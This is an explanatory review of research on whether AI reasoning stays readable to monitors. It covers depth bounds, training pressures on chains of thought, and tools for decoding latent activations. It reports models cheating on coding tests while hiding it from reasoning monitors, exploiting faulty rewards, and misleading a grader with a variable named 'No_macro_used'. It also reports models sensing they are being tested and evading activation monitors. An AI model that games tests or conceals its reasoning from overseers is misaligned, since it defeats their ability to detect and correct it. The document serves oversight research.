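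Depth grows very differently in other architectures. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations in a hidden state, and T_cot is the number of reasoning steps. O(…) means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | 
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, readable tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
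| Latent chain of thought, as in Coconut | O(L · T_cot(log T + log D)) |
| Permanent memory that people cannot read | No bound |

A standard transformer can combine information from all earlier tokens in parallel, so doubling the text adds very little depth. A recurrent network of the kind in the table passes information from token to token, so the longest path grows with the text. A latent chain of thought runs the whole network again at every step. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 such steps, its bound would rise from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million.

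The bound puts a number on the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. If a task needs more than 11,662 sequential operations, Gemma 3 27B can't complete it without writing something down along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems can't be solved in a few sequential steps, however much work happens in parallel.

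The bound does not measure how much hidden reasoning a model does, because the network may use only a small part of its available depth, and the shallowest equivalent circuit may be far shallower than the calculated figure. A low bound also does not rule out harmful influences that need few steps. In the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex could affect a diagnosis within a single forward pass. Tests such as the no-CoT time horizon measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but they require a trained model and may miss abilities it did not show in the test.

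The result also depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat Coconut's continuous thoughts as unreadable, but acknowledge that people might be able to decode them. If they can, the depth would drop back to that of one forward pass. Readable points are still only snapshots of the computation. A chain of thought often explains the steps between them, but other intermediate text might not.

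### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a rule that developers can apply before training a model, as part of a plan for companies to disclose such figures. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets four conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens it learned then, with no new symbols or vectors.
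- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded activations.
- Training does not send gradients, the signals for adjusting the network, back through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers.

Redwood calls the longest path between such points "NLS depth", short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It sets the limit on circuit size at 10²⁶ gates, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

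layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where the width is the D of the earlier formulas and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 1,048,576 tokens would have an NLS depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000.

The rule assigns these depths to the main designs, where F is the depth of one ordinary forward pass:

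| Design | NLS depth | Unwritten path |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened chain of thought | F | One forward pass |
| Whole network looped k times | k × F | All loops before the next token |
| Coconut with n continuous thoughts | n × F | The entire latent chain |
| Abstract chain of thought with n new symbols | n × F | Visible symbols without human meaning |
| Full-bandwidth transformer over n tokens | About n × F | Hidden states that accompany the text |

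By this reasoning, looping makes Inkling 2 Mini about twice as deep, since each token passes through 48 layers instead of 24. An ordinary model with 48 layers would be about as deep. Redwood still considers a doubling significant, because the depth of text-reasoning models has grown so slowly that doubling it would otherwise take years.

Feedback between tokens increases depth much more. Cai and colleagues' model has 32 layers, so over a 10,000-token solution its hidden stream can pass through 320,000 layers in sequence, even though the model writes all 10,000 tokens. WeChat AI's method does far more unwritten work per token than a standard model, but in parallel. Making the text four times as long adds only log₂ 4 = 2 steps to each operation that combines information from all tokens. In published work, the largest model with extra unwritten computation is hardly deeper than before. The feedback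 designs that increase depth most have appeared only in models of about one to four billion parameters.

Redwood acknowledges that its measure, NLS depth, can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth because of a long sequence of operations that do very little computing, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition. By design, NLS depth also doesn't reflect whether anyone can still understand the text, so it would stay the same if a length penalty turned a model's reasoning into gibberish.

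## Does training for shorter or better reasoning make it less readable?

Measures of depth cannot show how training affects readability, so researchers have to test that effect directly. Training can target the length of the reasoning, the success of the final answer, or how the reasoning looks to a monitor.

### Paying for brevity

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps with a length penalty. They tied the penalty to correct answers so that the model got no extra reward for a short wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, the average length of its reasoning fell from 71 sentences to 24.

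A second language model then graded the text from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The combined score is √(coverage × legibility), so a text with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 gets about 3.46.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
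| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The score fell on every test and kept falling as training went on. But the largest drop was only 8%, for text about a third as long, so most of what the model cut had little effect on the score. The score measures how well the text explains the answer, not whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

Tighter length limits had the opposite effect in another experiment. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied the maximum length of its responses. They added hints to test questions and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the share of affected answers that the monitor flags by the share of unaffected answers it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of affected answers and 25% of unaffected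 ones scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The average score was 0.36 with a training limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the model's answers improved slightly as the limit rose. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a higher limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning. All three scores are close to what random guessing would achieve, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how useful such a monitor would be.

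A length penalty rewards the model for every word it drops, including useful ones, while a limit doesn't penalize words below the maximum. But *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found that length penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability after controlling for accuracy.

### Letting models invent a shorthand

The savings can be larger if the model no longer has to write ordinary language. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, let language models design their own notation for reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

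1. A model sees a few dozen solved problems and invents a compact symbolic language for solving others like them.
2. The researchers try each language on new problems and record which answers are right and how many tokens they took.
3. The model receives the shortest correct solutions and uses them to improve the languages. The best languages survive unchanged.
4. After several generations, the model chooses one language or a combination of languages for each new question.

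On seven benchmarks, this cut the number of generated tokens to between a third and a sixth of what ordinary written reasoning needed, at similar accuracy. The models' weights stayed the same, so the result shows what existing models can do when asked. It doesn't show whether training with a length penalty would lead them to the same notation.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* describes its aim as developing languages that models can read, whether or not humans can. Each language comes with a written card that lists its symbols, its grammar and the reasoning step each symbol stands for. A monitor with this card would have something like a compiler's debug information. The card could also be wrong, as debug information can, if a model used a symbol differently from its definition. The experiment measured accuracy and cost, not whether a monitor could follow the notation. A shorthand that emerged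 during training would be harder to read because nobody would have written a card for it.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Earlier researchers had noticed that monitorability often improves at the start of reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. To test how general this is, Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter one for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. The table shows the change in the hint score, averaged over both models.

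| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because it uses the best version of the model from the first 300 steps. Even with that selection, the gain was uneven. After training on science problems alone, the larger model became much less monitorable on code. Training on following precise instructions helped most, even when it came last. Adding 600 steps of it after other training raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64.

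Models kept getting better at most tasks after their monitorability had levelled off, and for some kinds of problem ability and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Monitorability was also lower after training on harder problems, at 0.21 for a model trained on problems it could solve at most half the time, compared with 0.39 after training on easier ones. Xiong and colleagues think a model that rarely finds the right answer gets too little reward to settle into a consistent way of reasoning.

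Part of the gain in monitorability may come from how it was tested. The more monitorable models attended more to the question, which contained the hint, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. Such a model may mention the hint more often without relying more on what it writes. To check this, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of the written reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. This measure agreed with the hint score on most tasks in the larger model, but the agreement was less consistent in the smaller one.

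These models received rewards for doing what the question asked. Yan and Hewitt, whose models learned to break a word limit while reasoning about how to keep it, tested the effect of a faulty reward by training each model twice, once with the correct reward and once with the faulty one. Models trained with the correct reward exploited the task in 5% of attempts on average, and those trained with the faulty one did so in 87%. A monitor reading the reasoning scored only 0.13 on a measure similar to the hint score.

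To make the question match the reward again, Yan and Hewitt show a language model some attempts with high and low rewards, have it guess what the reward favours, and add the guess to the question during training. The models being trained then wrote openly about pursuing the faulty goal, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This lets developers see the misbehaviour and correct the reward, but it does not by itself stop the misbehaviour.

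### Drift into unreadable text

The drift away from English that Korbak and colleagues warned of had already happened in at least one model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without readable examples to imitate. It first trained the successor, R1, on readable reasoning.

A rerun did not reproduce the finding in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) that R1 still often wrote gibberish. In the original test, a grading model rated about 20% of R1's chains of thought on hard science questions as highly illegible. The rerun used a different hosting company and found none in that range, and the share of wrong answers dropped from 40% to 29%. The original host had probably set up the model badly. Jose accepted the criticism and agreed that the data did not support some of the paper's claims.

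OpenAI's o3 is a better example, because its reasoning contained strings of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" with no clear meaning in context. Some researchers think this is the normal result of rewarding only answers. Others object that many later models write much plainer text, and blame something particular to o3's training. Before its safety training, o3 repeated these words less but already used some words in unusual senses. Developers seldom publish everything they do to a model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether other models' reasoning was plain on its own or because developers deliberately corrected it.

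Repeating a meaningless word also uses tokens. If the repetition doesn't improve the answer, a length penalty should remove it. So o3's odd vocabulary is weak evidence that efficient reasoning must become unreadable.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks harmless

The best-known warning about training is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The paper first showed how useful written reasoning could be for monitoring. While one of OpenAI's most advanced models was learning to program, it found two widespread ways to pass tests without doing the work. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions.

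Developers could use such a monitor during training to penalize the model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, on programming tasks where they could independently detect one common form of cheating. Early in training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often.

Later, the model without the penalty cheated more and more, but it wrote about the cheating openly, and the monitor caught almost every case. The penalized model cheated less often, though still at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the penalized model had stopped cheating.

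Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure directly on the reasoning, even if this meant a slightly weaker or more expensive model. The term "monitorability tax" originally referred to this sacrifice. They also worried that rewarding shorter reasoning could move more of the reasoning into the model's activations, but they had not yet seen this become a problem.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it inspectable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways rewarding safe-looking answers can affect the reasoning. First, a model that learns to make its answers look safe may do the same with everything it writes, including its reasoning. Second, harmless-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training strengthens both. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each.

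Developers can also grade the reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had done this while training some of its models, investigated, and judged that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The finding fits the early phase of Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which light pressure did no visible harm, but nobody knows in advance where that phase ends.

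### Predicting which rewards do damage

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to predict the effect of a reward before training starts. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the output o and a part that depends on the chain of thought c:

r = r_output(o) + r_CoT(c)

The output reward determines what the model has to work out, and the reasoning reward determines what it may write along the way. The two rewards conflict when reasoning that scores well can't also describe the computation the output requires. This happens, for example, when cheating raises the output reward but mentioning it lowers the reasoning reward. A reward for writing the reasoning entirely in capital letters creates no conflict, because the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. Some reasoning rewards help, such as one for sound steps that lead to a better answer.

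The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, keeping track of coin flips and writing code with a hidden flaw. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage, because training could have ended before the model learned to satisfy both parts of the reward.

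The same reasoning helps explain the mixed results on length. When a text can be both short and clear, the model can satisfy a length penalty by cutting padding, without becoming harder to read. In the coin task, one penalty was so strict that the model had to use abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be sure what they referred to. How much a length penalty reduces readability should therefore depend on how much redundant text the model starts with and how strict the penalty is. Anwar and colleagues' scores were lower after 200 steps than after 100, which is consistent with this.

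Yan and Hewitt's result lies outside the prediction because their models became harder to monitor without any reward on the reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the important computation happens in the written reasoning, but a model hardly needs to write out steps to exceed a word limit. Baker and colleagues similarly noted that the cheating in their experiment was simple, and that a model might find it much harder to carry out a complicated scheme without writing about it.

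### Rewarding reasoning that informs the reader

Training could also make reasoning more informative. The obvious method is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but Anwar and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues got only limited and inconsistent gains this way. The method also requires knowing in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, instead reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output in general. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For attempt i among n attempts at the same query q, the reward is

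log p(oᵢ | q, cᵢ) − log [(1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | q, cₖ)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to output oᵢ after a given chain of thought. Suppose there are four attempts. The model gives the first output a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading that particular reasoning would tell nobody anything about the output. In practice the researchers also divide by the output's length.

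They prove a limit on what any monitor can gain. Let Y be the property the monitor looks for, such as cheating, and δ the improvement in the best possible accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the query. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; c | q))

where I(Y; c | q) is the information that the reasoning adds about Y. Reasoning can reveal a great deal about the output and still almost nothing about Y, such as the influence of the patient's sex in the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues. More mutual information therefore makes monitoring possible without guaranteeing that it works.

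*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies the method after other training has done damage. This version concentrates on the least informative reasoning and penalizes the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given chain of thought, to discourage it from raising its score by reasoning in a private code. One test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without showing it in its reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy just to write more.

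| Model | Cheated | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11% |
| After mutual-information training | 27% | 37% | 3.9% | 49% |
| After training to write more | 64% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 27% |

The model cheated much less after mutual-information training. The monitor caught a larger share of the remaining cheating but still missed most of it. Both retrained models wrote about 235 tokens on average, so length does not explain the difference.

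For the compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56% of the lost readability score on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. Here a reward for longer text worked about as well, which suggests that the main fix was restoring some of the steps the model had dropped.

Training can make reasoning more readable and shorter at the same time. When Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy in predicting unsafe answers rose from 61% to 70%, with safe and unsafe answers weighted equally, while the average length of the reasoning fell from 482 tokens to 429. On a set of ethical judgments, however, the same method roughly doubled the length of another model's reasoning.

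### Small models and short runs

Xiong and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters. Small models have to write out steps that a larger one might complete in a single forward pass, so they may show more of their reasoning than leading models would on the same problems. Yan and Hewitt used models of up to about 120 billion parameters, but on three narrow tasks with rewards designed to induce cheating. Their results show that training with a faulty reward can hide misbehaviour, but not how often ordinary training does so.

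A run of a few hundred steps can also miss slow changes. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a short run would have shown only the benefits of penalizing suspicious reasoning. And a single run cannot show effects that build up when developers train each new model on text from earlier ones.

OpenAI's findings differ on how longer training affects models' control over their reasoning text. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, found that models became less able to shape this text on request as training after the initial stage continued. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. A model with more control won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but a monitor has less reason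 to trust what it reads.

The November study also found that models which predict text better solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That improvement comes from the first stage of training, before anyone rewards the model for short reasoning or right answers. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Even if a developer avoids length penalties and never grades the reasoning, the reasoning could still become less informative as the model improves.

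## Can reasoning that is not written down be read by other means?

A developer who runs a model can save every number it computes, including the activations from reasoning that it doesn't write down. The difficulty is working out what those numbers mean. When debugging an optimized program, by contrast, a developer knows what a variable means but may find that its value is gone.

### Three ways to read activations

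Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, is a way to read hidden states that the model would not have turned into text. It applies the step that normally turns a hidden state into token scores, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from Coconut, which reasons in hidden states, or latent steps. The question was how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for the first hidden state included 3 and 10, and those for the next included 30. Later states gave 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70. A reader can reconstruct the whole solution from these numbers, but has to infer the multiplication and addition.

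Vocabulary projection shows only what a single token can express, so it can miss a number that takes several tokens or an idea that no single word expresses.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is being deceptive. They need examples in which they already know the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use a probe that computes two numbers from the activations aᵢ of each token i:

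vᵢ = θᵥ · aᵢ  (evidence for or against the property)
qᵢ = θ_q · aᵢ  (how much this token should count)

The probe learns θᵥ and θ_q during training. It converts the q's into weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the score for one layer is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 3 and −1, the score is 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6, which suggests that the property is present. The probe then combines the scores from several layers. This takes very little computation, but the probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect.

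An activation-to-text decoder is a second language model that describes activations in words. The hard part is training it, because nobody has a set of activations with correct translations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by training two models together at Anthropic. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from z alone. Training reduces the average error

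L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The score is the share of variance in h that the reconstruction explains. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it recovers h perfectly. The finished decoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require z to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the text that had produced each activation. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers eventually wrote garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose.

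### How much of a latent solution can be recovered

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, each on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The models took six latent steps per problem. One problem set was school arithmetic, and the other two were logic puzzles about whether an invented creature belongs to a category.

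They first tested whether the latent steps mattered by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. The table shows the average share of steps a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

| Model | Arithmetic | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 99% | 47–98% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69% | 0–0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 54% | 0.5–4% |
| Llama, written reasoning | 91% | 55–75% |
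| Llama, Coconut | 23% | 0% |
| Llama, CODI | 38% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without latent steps as with them. Earlier work attributed Coconut's success on such puzzles to a parallel search through many possible paths. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the models benefited instead from training on worked solutions. When they trained single networks that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent steps, the latent steps changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.4 percentage points. A monitor that decoded the latent steps on these puzzles would be reading something the answer hardly depended on.

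They therefore looked for readable solutions only in the arithmetic problems. A program started from the answer and searched backwards through the top ten tokens at each step for the numbers in a known correct solution. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the program found a complete solution 65% of the time, or 93% if it could take starting numbers from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 8–17% without numbers from the question and 65–71% with them. As a check, the program also looked for solutions to unrelated problems, and even the best of five such attempts succeeded only 2–8% of the time.

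These figures may be too low, because a model can solve a problem in a way not on the list. In one case, Coconut added three numbers at once, so an expected subtotal never appeared. But the search can also find a solution the model did not use. When a model answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. One question asked how much money a girl started with if she ended up with $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks. The hidden states contained the correct answer, 60, but gave more weight to 140, the answer the model wrote.

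An overseer usually has no correct solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to find the solution the model used. In one problem, a latent step had 17 as its top number. Using numbers in the question, this could have come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When they changed the 22 to 23, the 17 became 18, as it would under either formula. When they changed the 10 to 20, the step still showed 17, though the longer formula would give 7. The shorter formula passed all three tests.

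For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Its success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers. The rate was also up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model, but it changed little with model size for CODI.

Both methods used written solutions in training, which probably made the hidden states easier to translate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may not work on models that learn latent reasoning from the start. Longer reasoning was also harder to recover. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search for known solutions succeeded on 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. This is discouraging for oversight because the plans developers most want to detect would probably take many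 more steps.

### Catching a hint without the text

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect when a model relied on a hint. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 193", that always gave the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it answered correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. They gave the monitor only the run with the hint, so it had to infer whether the model would have answered correctly without the hint.

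The researchers compared four versions of the billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately and one reasoned in writing. The other two reasoned in latent steps, one using CODI and the other using SIM-CoT, a variant with a decoder trained to turn each latent step back into a written one. Because some models ignored hints, the researchers first trained all four to use hints.

The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. Another, an ordinary language model, read the written reasoning. The researchers also trained language models to detect reliance on the hint from a model's visible text, its vocabulary projections or the SIM-CoT decoder's output. They trained probes on the activations at the answer as well.

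Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were trained on problems like those in GSM8K (mathematics) and ECQA (common-sense questions). SVAMP and SIQA test whether the monitors still work on other mathematics problems and common-sense questions, respectively.

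| Model and monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning: answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning: full text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
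| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The untrained language model scored 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.67 on ECQA when it read the written reasoning. Flagging every answer that matched the hint never scored above 0.74.

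Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written. In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on a hint, because the reasoning contradicted the answer. In one case the steps led to 80, but the model answered 60, as the hint suggested. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. For common-sense questions, the figures were only 26% and 7%, because such questions allow plausible arguments for many answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with text from unrelated questions, the monitor's score on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

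SIM-CoT's decoder was less useful than its purpose suggests. On ECQA, every latent step came out as a phrase beginning with "People". On math problems, its output looked like calculation steps but was often nonsense. For a problem whose solution is 600 − 198 − 209 = 193, it produced equations such as 198 + 100 = 278.

The results for probes are encouraging but narrow. The SIM-CoT probe fell to 0.53 on SIQA, little better than guessing, and the CODI probe also dropped sharply. Probes on the models without latent steps held up better. The best probes read the answer, where the hint has its effect, so their success doesn't show that anyone could follow a long latent plan. The experiment covers only one small base model and one kind of hint, which the researchers had trained the models to rely on.

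### Descriptions of larger models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their decoder to far larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. These models reason in text, so the experiments show what a decoder can reveal beyond a written chain of thought. In one training episode, the developers told another model, Claude Mythos Preview, not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Its written output did not explain why, but the decoder's output described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

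The decoder also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The researchers decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the decoder's descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

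Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. More realistic test questions generally led to fewer flags. In another experiment, the decoder's description indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned the text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so at least some of what the decoder describes affects what the model does.

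However, many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean history, the decoder named a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure this rate only for claims about the text the model had read, because they could check those claims against the text.

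Philosophers distinguish between identifying something and describing it. Directions that mistakenly call a café a bakery can still lead someone to the right building. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can similarly contain enough information to pick out the right activation while wrongly explaining what that activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also objects to treating good reconstruction as proof of faithfulness, and suggests training the model to be easier to decode.

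Other work makes the decoder's claims easier to test. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the text behind an activation and have a separate model answer questions from that reconstruction, so a person can inspect the reconstruction before trusting the answer. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

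*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method on models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. The method decodes the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model into a description, and it recovered the word in most cases. Because the word was known, the researchers could check whether a plausible description was true. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned, the method did better than a test without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

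Decoding every activation would also take a lot of computation. The Anthropic decoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 110,000 tokens per benchmark task, so decoding one task at a single layer would take about 55 million tokens. A developer therefore has to choose which activations to decode and may miss the important ones. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the decoder detected less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

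### Could latent reasoning be easier to oversee?

Some researchers suspect that latent reasoning might be safer than text if someone can build good tools to read it. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* make this case, although their author still leans towards the opposite view. A model can write misleading reasoning, and many models can change how they write it on request. Latent steps contain no text to manipulate, so a model probably has less control over how a decoder will interpret them. They are also compact, so there are fewer places to search for an idea that written reasoning might spread over hundreds of tokens.

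How well latent reasoning can be read depends on the tools used to read it. One decoder, built to answer questions about CODI's latent steps, gave answers that were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder would give the final answer to the problem, probably because all its training tasks had involved that answer.

*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that latent steps are useful only if they carry information that would be lost in converting them to tokens, and that vocabulary projection loses the same information. Most latent steps may have no short and accurate translation into English. The readable models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study gained little from latent reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to whether useful latent steps can be read.

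Deception makes translation harder. Suppose a decoder learns to recover the request that led to a latent step. A model that intends to write secure code and one that intends to sabotage it may both have received the request "Please write me secure code". The decoder can recover this request perfectly in both cases without revealing the sabotage. Latent steps may also be open to manipulation. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models evaded monitors that read their activations.

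*Reflections on Neuralese* also points out that better tools for reading latent reasoning would probably work on models that reason in text. Overseers of those models could then check the text against the decoder's output, and a contradiction between the two could be a warning. Comparisons that favour latent reasoning usually set good decoders against text alone. To show that latent reasoning is easier to oversee, its supporters would need to compare it with text and decoders together.

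### Decompiling without debug information

A decompiler turns machine code back into readable source code. Suppose a programmer has only the optimized version of f, without its debug information. A good decompiler might produce this:

```
int sub_1(int p) {
    sub_2(p);
    return 2 * p + 1;
}
```

The calculation is right because the processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does. The names are made up, and the types are partly guesses. Nothing shows whether the original variables were called x and y, or why the author wanted them.

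Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares reading a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the machine code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and its activations to the program's memory. A reverse engineer must work out which parts of memory form a variable and what that variable means. Olah considers doing the same for activations the central task in understanding a network, because a parameter makes sense only if one knows what it connects.

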